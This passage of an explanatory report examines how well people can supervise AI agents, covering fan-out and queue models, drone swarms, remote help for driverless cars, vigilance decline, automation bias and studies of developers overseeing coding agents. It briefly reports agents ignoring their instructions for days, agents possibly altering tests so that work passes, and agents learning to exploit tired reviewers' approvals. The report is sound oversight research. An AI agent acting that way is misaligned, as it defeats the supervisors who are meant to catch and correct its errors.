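AISI had itself criticised this kind of research a year earlier. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes its complaint that many tests for AI deception relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Hernández-Orallo, whose measures of capability and control were discussed earlier, told Transformer that the science of evaluation was "non-existent". AISI's more recent work is better in this respect because it varies the instructions and the model's information while keeping the situation fixed. Such experiments can show what causes a particular model to act outside its scope in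 a particular setting, which helps in fixing the problem.

Most of these studies measured whether agents obeyed limits, not whether anyone could have corrected or stopped them in time. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ignored their instructions for days, but lost their access soon after Hugging Face acted. To measure how controllability changes with capability, researchers would have to give several models of known capability the same ordinary tasks, have supervisors try to redirect or stop them midway, and record how often the supervisors succeeded before the damage was done.

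## How many autonomous systems one person can supervise

A supervisor must turn her attention to an agent before she can redirect or stop it, and with several agents she has to divide that attention. Engineers were studying this problem long before AI agents existed, mostly with drones and ground robots. In supervisory control, a term associated with the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, a person sets goals, checks progress and occasionally steps in, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. For example, a supervisor gives a drone a destination and later changes its route, rather than flying it manually with a joystick. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) noted in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that people increasingly had to manage several such processes at once.

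### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The usual estimate of how many machines one person can handle comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. The estimate requires two measurements: neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person takes to serve the robot each time it needs attention.

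Suppose the software company now runs several billing agents, each moving a different group of customers. An agent works for 20 minutes before it needs an answer from the supervisor, and each answer takes her two minutes. One agent therefore uses 2 minutes in every 22, or 1/11 of her time. Fan-out, the number of agents that would use all of it, is the inverse of that fraction:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

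If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of its supervisor's attention, she can supervise 20/2 + 1 = 11 agents. The "plus one" is the agent she has just served. While it works alone, she can serve the ten others for two minutes each and return to it just as it needs her again.

Neglect time depends on the task as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. If the obstacles are closer together, it stops sooner. A larger field with the same density of obstacles makes no difference, because the robot still travels the same distance between stops.

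A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Slowing the robot down would lengthen its neglect time, since it would take longer to reach the next tree. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic, which might work alone for a long time but could take even longer to instruct. If a similar change raised the billing agents' neglect time from 20 minutes to 60 but their interaction time from 2 minutes to 15, fan-out would fall from 11 to 5.

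Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer can't see when a person stops thinking about one robot and starts on the next. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out directly and use the equation to calculate interaction time. For example, if the supervisor can keep only six agents going, each interaction must take her 20/5 = 4 minutes, even if she spends only two of them typing.

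One way to measure fan-out is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. This can underestimate how many robots a person can supervise if the task limits performance before the person's attention does. For example, a third robot adds nothing when there are only two targets to find, and robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way.

### Waiting for attention

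The basic formula assumes that the supervisor reaches every agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting. It may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, or it may wait because she has lost awareness of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs her. The time she takes to get her bearings once she does turn to it counts as part of the interaction. Their formula is

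fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each billing agent waits two minutes per interaction, fan-out falls from 11 to 20/4 + 1 = 6.

Adding waiting time to interaction time treats the wait as time the supervisor loses. That is reasonable when she hasn't noticed a problem, because she isn't helping any agent then, but less reasonable when an agent is queueing, because she is helping another one. If all the waiting were queueing, each agent would need her for 2 minutes in every 24, and she could keep twelve agents in rotation, although each would be idle for longer. The length of the queue also depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to find. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula only as an upper limit.

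The waiting times came from twelve people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most had military or piloting experience, but none had operated real drones. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events that required new plans and one with thirteen. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table of text, and the next showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

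Most of the delay came from waits caused by failure to notice, which averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier sessions into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 45% reduction in fan-out caused by the two-minute wait in the billing example is within that range.

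Even the most automated version lost 36% of its predicted capacity. Users of the version that suggested changes unexpectedly became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped noticing which drones needed their attention. They struggled to control the four drones they had. Only the revised formula reflected this difficulty.

That weak comparison is the only one between the predictions and measured performance. The fleet always had four drones, so the experiment could not show whether performance would level off at the predicted number. The predictions also came from the same sessions they were meant to explain. Each version had only three people, so the differences between versions could partly be due to the people. The experiment is better evidence that unnoticed problems can cause more delay than queues do.

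### The supervisor as a queue

The length of the queue can be calculated if the agents are alike and their timing is random. In this model, the averages are still 20 minutes and 2 minutes, but both times follow an exponential distribution. An agent that has worked for 15 minutes is therefore as likely to need help in the next minute as one that has just started. One supervisor answers requests in the order they arrive.

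With *N* agents, the probability that nobody needs the supervisor is

1 / [sum over *k* from 0 to *N* of *N*!/(*N* − *k*)! × 0.1ᵏ],

where 0.1 is the interaction time divided by the neglect time. For 11 agents this comes to 16.3%, so she is busy for a fraction *U* = 83.7% of the time. Let *W* be the average number of minutes from the arrival of a request to its completion. Each agent makes one request every 20 + *W* minutes, so together the agents make *N*/(20 + *W*) requests a minute. The supervisor completes *U*/2 a minute. In the long run these rates must be equal, which gives

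*W* = 2*N*/*U* − 20.

For 11 agents, *W* is about 6.3 minutes. She spends two of those minutes on the request itself, and the agent waits for the other 4.3 entirely because of the random timing. If the agents called at perfectly regular intervals, none of them would have to wait.

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Minutes from request to completion | Average number of agents working |
|---|---|---|---|
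| 1 | 9% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 52% | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 66% | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 11.1 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 20.1 | 10.0 |
| 30 | almost 100% | 40.0 | 10.0 |

The last column can never exceed ten, because the supervisor answers at most one request every two minutes and each answer gives an agent 20 minutes of work. Raising the number of agents from 11 to 20 adds fewer than two working agents and more than triples the time each request takes. Beyond 20, each extra agent adds two minutes to every agent's delay and almost nothing to the work done.

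Delays rise steeply when the supervisor is busy almost all the time, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and she needs spare time to clear the backlog. With six agents she is free for about 29 minutes in every hour, so she soon catches up. With 15 agents she is free for only about two minutes, and the next bunch usually arrives before she has dealt with the last one.

The effect would be even stronger if requests came from outside at a steady average rate, as calls to a help desk do. The average time to complete a two-minute request would then be 2/(1 − *U*) minutes, which is 4 minutes when the supervisor is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 90% and 200 minutes at 99%. Delays grow less sharply with a fixed team of agents because an agent that is already waiting doesn't make new requests.

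Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance deteriorated significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor should supervise at most eight billing agents, because a ninth would keep her busy 73% of the time. The model doesn't include this deterioration, so in it she works as fast and as well in the eighth hour as in the first.

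How much a delay matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that has paused loses only time. But if the company holds each deletion for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it, a supervisor with 15 agents and an average delay of 11.1 minutes would often answer after the deletion had gone through.

Real teams may also contain machines with different needs. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles together. In a mixed team, one long request can hold up many short ones, and the order in which the operator handles them matters more.

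### Serving requests and watching for trouble

Fan-out and the queue both count the calls an agent makes to its supervisor, so they miss errors the agent doesn't notice. If a billing agent converts Canadian dollars at the wrong rate for 20 minutes and all its tests still pass, the calculation counts that time as successful neglect.

Olsen and Goodrich saw a version of this problem in robots. A robot can score well on a measure of current progress because it is approaching its target quickly, even though it is driving into a dead end. In their experiments, people often recognised such a mistake and stepped in before the robot detected any problem. A supervisor therefore has to look for problems on her own initiative, as well as respond when an agent asks for help.

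Greater autonomy makes the first job easier and can make the second harder. The original billing agent took one action about every fourteen seconds, and its supervisor needed thirty seconds to read each one. If she spent an entire two-minute interaction reading, she would read four actions.

| Neglect time | Fan-out | Actions between interactions | Share she could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 11 | 83 | 4.8% |
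| 1 hour | 31 | 250 | 1.6% |
| 4 hours | 121 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

From the first row to the last, the number of agents one person supervises rises from 11 to 121, but the amount of unobserved work per interaction also increases twelvefold. This may be fine if the agents have become so reliable that they hardly ever make silent errors, but the fan-out figure alone cannot show whether they have.

Watching can be included in the calculation. Say the supervisor looks at every agent for one minute in every ten, whether or not it has asked for anything. Each agent then takes 1/11 of her time for serving and 1/10 for watching, so she can manage

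1 / (1/11 + 1/10) ≈ 5.2 agents.

If neglect time rises to four hours, serving each agent takes only 1/121 of her time. She can still manage only about nine agents, because watching ten would take all her time. To supervise more, she has to look less often or more briefly, or have something else watch them. The calculation also overestimates how many agents she can supervise, because it assumes that she recognises trouble whenever she looks, but people's attention fades during long monitoring.

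A measured neglect time can hide this choice. Olsen and Goodrich note that people who don't trust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time in practice. Conversely, if the billing supervisor comes to trust her agents and stops checking them, her measured fan-out rises even though the agents have not improved.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Results vary widely. In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, one person controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did for themselves. One person controlled many more vehicles in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

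Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with an emphatic yes. They studied the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for information and targets. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles by the paper's count, although its breakdown for the day with the most vehicles adds up to 86. The swarm also had 30 to 125 simulated vehicles, which the commander directed in the same way. The exercise included larger swarms too, but two commanders shared the work of supervising the largest, which had 140 physical vehicles.

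The team wrote a mission plan in phases beforehand, and the commander decided when to start each phase rather than attending to these vehicles one at a time. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could also order an action, such as surveying a building, for which software would choose suitable vehicles nearby. Drones with low batteries flew home on their own. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

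Fan-out must therefore be counted in groups here. Images of the commander's display show six groups setting off in one case and five actions in progress in another. If the commander handles about six groups, that is close to the number the waiting-time formula gives for the billing agents. A group of fifty vehicles needs few more decisions than a group of fifteen, as long as its members can follow the same order.

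Other people did much of the remaining work. Safety spotters stood in the field, staff changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and somebody walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones disabled by simulated enemies. A team member in another part of the command centre set up the software that passed orders to the vehicles. The exercise showed that one person can command such a swarm with the support of a team.

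Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every few seconds from readings such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates reached the level they count as overload. That supports their conclusion, but the measurements had gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload with a model. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled in most of its readings statistically.

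The larger limitation is that there were only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours every week. Their performance is good evidence of what experts can do, but poor evidence of how a newly trained operator would perform.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) says the same team designed its system for a still larger swarm, with one operator commanding up to 250 vehicles. DARPA deliberately restricted the launch area and the deployment time, so crowding could limit the swarm before the commander's attention did. Olsen and Goodrich's robots similarly blocked one another in the corner of a field.

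### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have the largest published ratio of vehicles to human staff from a commercial service. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

Fewer cars are on the road at any moment than are in the fleet, since some are parked or charging. Waymo reports over four million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, that distance takes about 267,000 hours of driving, which means nearly 1,600 cars are moving at once on average. The ratio then falls to about 23 moving cars per assistant.

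The assistants respond to requests from these cars rather than watching them. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, it sends a request to a shared pool, and an available assistant gives information or suggests a path, which the car can reject. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that an interaction typically lasts seconds and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers. The car continues to drive while it waits, and Waymo doesn't intend the requests to help it avoid collisions.

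The ratio can be this high because the interactions are short and a late answer usually does little harm, since the car can manage without one. The trucking company Aurora (2026) describes a similar safeguard. If nobody answers one of its driverless trucks, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway.

But we can't infer much from the ratio about how autonomous the cars are, because it doesn't show how often they request help. If each request took thirty seconds and Waymo's assistants were busy 70% of the time, they could answer about 5,900 requests an hour, or one from each moving car every 16 minutes. If each request took five minutes, they could answer only one per car every 2.7 hours. Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and all of them declined to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*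 (2026).

The report also describes an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In a queue model, this exchange would count as a success, because the car sent a request, a person answered it and the car moved on. Measures of capacity therefore need to be paired with a measure of the quality of the answers.

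The companies also use their staff differently. Tesla's operators answer a queue of requests, much as Waymo's do, but the senator's report says they can also take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. An operator driving one car cannot advise another, so if a company's operators often drove cars remotely, its ratio of cars to staff would not be comparable with Waymo's.

| Setting | Systems per person | What the person does | Who watches for trouble |
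|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell's simulation | 4 drones | Replans routes and carries out or vetoes attacks | The operator |
| Adams and colleagues' exercise | 81 to 93 physical vehicles, plus simulated ones | Starts and adjusts plans for groups | The commander, with safety spotters in the field |
| Waymo | About 43 cars in the fleet, perhaps 23 of them moving | Answers cars' requests | The car |

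In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that commercial drone delivery at scale makes business sense but will require a single responsible person. A useful ratio of drones to supervisors would need to specify whether that person launches the drones, answers their requests or watches them fly.

### Why software agents are different

The supervisor of a driverless car already knows what the car is supposed to do and what a road looks like. A software agent's task might change within a day from moving billing records to rewriting a tax calculation, and two agents under the same supervisor may be doing unrelated work.

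*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) explains part of the difference. Much conventional automation follows a policy written in advance, such as a known sequence of repairs for a failed server. An agent based on a language model generates its plan as it runs. A supervisor can learn a fixed policy once and understand every machine that follows it, but she has to work out each agent's plan separately. Foster identifies how to allocate people's attention as the main question in overseeing such agents, whereas conventional systems are organised around giving commands.

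Returning to an agent after an interruption therefore takes longer. Cummings and Mitchell recognised this delay in drone supervision but couldn't separate it from the rest of the interaction, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when she had understood its situation. If the billing supervisor needs four minutes to recall what an agent was doing and read what has changed, and two more to answer, interaction time rises from two minutes to six and fan-out falls from 11 to about 4. In the queue model, four such agents keep her busy 76% of the time, and each request takes nearly 12 minutes.

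Catching up probably also takes longer the more an agent has done. Say she needs two minutes to answer and another minute for every ten minutes that the agent has worked alone. Then

fan-out = neglect time / (2 + neglect time/10) + 1.

This gives a fan-out of 6 for a neglect time of 20 minutes, 8.5 for an hour and 10.2 for four hours. Fan-out never reaches 11, however long the agent can work alone. If the supervisor didn't have to catch up, it would be 121 at four hours. Longer autonomous runs help much less if she has to understand what happened during each one. She can skip some of the reading, but then she observes less of the work.

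Software agents have some advantages over vehicles. A billing agent working on a copy of the database can usually wait for an hour without harm, while a drone waiting in mid-air uses up its battery. The supervisor can also group similar work. If twenty agents are making the same change to twenty sets of records, she may be able to understand the change once and direct them together, as the OFFSET commander did. She can't do this with twenty agents on unrelated tasks, so a company would be wrong to expect the same fan-out from them.

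A company could find its own limit by using Olsen and Goodrich's method of adding agents until the amount of correct work stops rising. It would need to check a sample of the results independently. If it relied on the agents' own reports of finished tasks, it would count work with unreported errors as correct and overestimate how many agents one person can supervise.

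## How human attention fails during long monitoring

A supervisor may check an agent in time, look directly at a bad action and still approve it. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch radar screens, X-ray images and instrument panels. The failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he simulated the job in a laboratory. A pointer like a clock hand moved round a blank face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it for two hours and had to report each double jump. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and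 more than one in four after that.

Psychologists call the decline in attention during long monitoring the vigilance decrement. It is steepest in the first half-hour, and effort alone doesn't seem to prevent it. Klein and Feltmate report in *The vigilance decrement* (2025) that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The watcher may become less able to tell a double jump from a single one, or she may tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before reporting one. False alarms help to distinguish these explanations, because a more cautious watcher misses more double jumps but also raises fewer false alarms.

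Signal detection theory models each observation as a score that is higher on average for real targets than for non-targets. In this model, the watcher responds when the score passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average scores for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. She misses more targets if *d*′ falls or if her threshold rises.

In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people's threshold for reporting a target rises over time, although the people in their experiment did not detect fewer targets as it went on. In the same year J. Mackworth and Taylor found a clear fall in *d*′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. A review in the 1970s listed more than ten studies with no fall in *d*′, while much of the evidence for a fall came from one kind of clock test and the same two researchers.

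People may also stop paying attention because they doze, glance away or daydream. This reduces both correct reports and false alarms, so in the data it resembles a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater caution. Some of the recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review find a loss of sensitivity, but the studies more consistently find greater caution and lapses of attention.

If the billing supervisor misses a problem, the right remedy depends on why she missed it. If she has stopped looking at the log, a break may help, but a clearer log may not. If she is looking but has grown reluctant to raise an alarm, her company may need to reduce the consequences she faces for false alarms.

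The clock figures don't transfer directly to her job, because reading an agent's log takes more thought than following a pointer. Network security analysts are a closer comparison. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how they sift through monotonous streams of mostly false alerts for long periods.

### Why people miss rare errors

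People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to give up each search sooner.

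Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Cancer is rare in that work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists later read the same images as a single set, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

A higher threshold for reporting a target explains many of the misses during long monitoring. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly enlarged disk in a row of six disks. As targets rose from 2% to 36% of trials, people reported more real targets and also raised more false alarms.

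A high threshold can even be the best policy. Suppose the billing supervisor has a *d*′ of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, whether she misses a bad action or raises a needless alarm. If half the agent's actions are bad, she should set her threshold midway between the two averages, and she will miss 16% of the bad ones. If 1% are bad, her best threshold is

*d*′/2 + ln(0.99/0.01)/*d*′ ≈ 3.3

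standard deviations above the average harmless action, and she will miss 90% of the bad ones.

If 100 out of 10,000 actions were bad, she would then miss 90 of them and raise about five false alarms. With the midway threshold, she would miss only 16 but raise nearly 1,600 false alarms. Her reluctance to raise alarms is therefore sensible if the two mistakes are equally harmful. It is a serious error if a wrongly deleted record does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, and she may find that hard to remember after 500 false alarms.

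### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested it with students who had to watch gauges and respond to certain events in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out events and was usually right.

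The aid sometimes failed to mention an event that the gauges showed plainly. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97%. Missing such an event is an error of omission. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students made an error of commission by following this advice about 65% of the time.

Relying on the aid can still be worthwhile overall. If an aid points out 99 of every 100 events, and its user responds to all of those and catches 59% of the rest, she catches 99.6% in total, compared with 97% alone. But her mistakes are then concentrated in the cases where the aid is wrong. If a billing agent writes the summary that its supervisor uses to check its work, she is most likely to miss the errors that the agent misunderstood or left out.

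### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Her examples came largely from industrial control rooms. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not automate, often the hardest ones.

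Automation also removes the practice that would prepare people for the difficult cases it leaves to them. Suppose a developer used to fix 200 billing faults a year, ten of them difficult. If an agent now fixes the other 190, she faces the ten difficult ones without the routine work that taught her how the system behaves. By the time she takes over, something has already gone wrong, so the work requires more skill than usual when she is less skilled from lack of practice.

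Bainbridge saw a problem in installing an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then asking a person to check that it is working well. She cited vigilance research as evidence that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour when little happens. She also suspected that early automated plants worked partly because their operators had learned to do the job by hand, which their successors would not have done.

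Her paper draws on industrial experience and other people's studies, and does not measure how fast skills fade. Its main claim for agents is that supervisors get fewer chances to practise as the agents improve, unless somebody arranges other practice for them.

### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

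Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic thinks this is because people move from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

Fewer manual approvals therefore don't necessarily mean less oversight. Suppose one developer approves all 2,000 of the billing agent's actions at five seconds each, without really reading them. She spends about two hours and 47 minutes and might catch nothing. A colleague approves everything automatically, watches the test results and interrupts three times when they look wrong. The colleague may well have exercised more control.

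But the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If the mix is the same for everyone, corrections rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction, and that part of the change may come from the default settings, which push beginners towards approving each action.

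The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same results less favourably, stressing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Both readings fit the data. Choosing between them would require knowing how many bad actions each group let through, which the study didn't measure. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits if customers are comfortable with long unsupervised runs.

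Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help a supervisor whose attention has drifted, but only if the agent recognises that it is unsure.

The study also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A person had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made these estimates, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. About 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Most of those were presumably fine, so the irreversible mistakes a supervisor needs to catch are rarer than any target in the luggage experiment.

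### Interviews with 17 developers

Usage data can't show what a person was thinking when she allowed an agent's action. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents every day. To supervise an agent, the developers set limits and standing instructions before it started, planned the work with it, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the result.

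Most of the developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did look at it mostly skimmed. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer said they usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the result was the most common kind of oversight, but the developers found it harder to understand code they had not written. Each time the agent fixed something, they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. To save time, they relied on four shortcuts.

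| What the developers relied on | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|
| The agent's plan, as a guide to what it did | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Passing tests, as proof that the code is right | The tests may be weak, or the agent may have changed them |
| A quick look at the output or a summary of it | Some errors leave the output looking normal |
| The agent's judgement, on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't tell when it is wrong |

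The last shortcut is close to automation bias. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they learned similar habits in training.

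Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to check everything. That seems fair, but a necessary shortcut can still let errors through. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because they record what people said about their work, and nobody checked the code for missed errors.

The sample also limits the findings. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, who deliberately chose experienced people at well-resourced companies. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary. They might watch more during longer tasks, or there might be more for them to miss.

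The interviews seem to conflict with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users actively monitor their agents. Differences in tasks and dates may explain part of this, since Anthropic's data run from late 2025 into 2026. But both could be true, because a developer who is doing something else will interrupt an agent when she notices it has been running for too long, and the usage data would record the interruption but not how little she had been watching.

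### One fly in place of the group

A correct answer can also hide a bad method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh report fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent used the data from one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have worked out an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. By chance that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the fault only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

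Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. This quick check is sensible, but it misses some errors. The programming languages Python and MATLAB number items differently, Python from zero and MATLAB from one. An agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame, and the program will still run and the plot will still look plausible.

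Reading the full record would reveal more but can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute would take about 29 minutes, longer than most people would need to look up the answer.

The fieldwork gives clear examples of errors that a competent reviewer could overlook, but it doesn't show how common they are. The laboratory gave its agents test tasks and examined the results afterwards, so the study provides little evidence about attention during long monitoring.

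### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and claim that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Their argument has four steps.

1. Good oversight needs alertness, knowledge of what the agent is doing, critical judgement and skill in the task itself.
2. People keep these abilities by using them, and agents take over much of the work that would use them.
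3. Developers design agents to run smoothly, with confident summaries and easy approvals, so supervisors have few occasions to think hard.
4. The supervisor's abilities therefore decline, just as the agent takes on work that needs closer supervision.

A feedback loop is also possible. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth explanations. The users' approval becomes a proxy that the agent can exploit, like the billing agent's tests.

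The paper's evidence is strongest for its claims about automation in general. For AI, the paper cites studies in which people relied too much on chatbots or thought less critically, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and a change in brain activity does not show that people have become worse at finding mistakes. The evidence about agents is mostly developers' own accounts, including the 17 interviews. Passi took part in the interviews, the fieldwork and this paper, so they aren't three independent sources.

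Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents are making their supervisors worse at catching errors, but they present this as a position rather than a finding. It's a reasonable prediction from Bainbridge's argument. A direct test would plant errors in agents' work, count how many each supervisor finds, and repeat this a year later, comparing the supervisors with people who had kept doing the work by hand.

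One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The paper replies that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a changing plan. It adds that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These points show that adapting is harder, but not that people will fail to adapt. The shift from approving to interrupting that Anthropic observed may be an early form of adaptation.

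### Approval fatigue and oversight saturation

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to Claude Code's default of asking before it runs a command or changes a file. Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce work faster than people can properly check it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of interacting agents.

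Saturated oversight and habitual approval can occur separately. If the billing supervisor has to approve all 2,000 actions within the agent's eight-hour day, her oversight is saturated from the start, however alert she is. If she only has to approve the 40 changes to live records, she has plenty of time, but after a year of harmless requests she may be clicking "allow" out of habit.

Saturation is the easier of the two to measure, because a company can count requests and time reviews. It is harder to say when a heavy load starts to damage judgement. Cummings and Mitchell cite a figure of being busy 70% of the time, but it comes from other kinds of supervisory work and might be different for people who read code.

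Approval fatigue is hard to measure because the most obvious metric, the approval rate, is a poor indicator of it. If ten requests in 1,000 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests and someone who reads nothing approves 100%. Turning on automatic approval isn't a clear sign of fatigue either, since a user may do it because she is tired of clicking or because she has good reason to trust the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. That would be a useful warning sign, although reviewers may also get faster as they get better at the job.

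The paper also suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, which directly measures how often she misses them. But the company would need to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If she catches seven out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Planting more would narrow that range but make errors less rare, and the luggage experiment suggests that she would then catch a larger share than she does in ordinary work.

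### How far performance can recover

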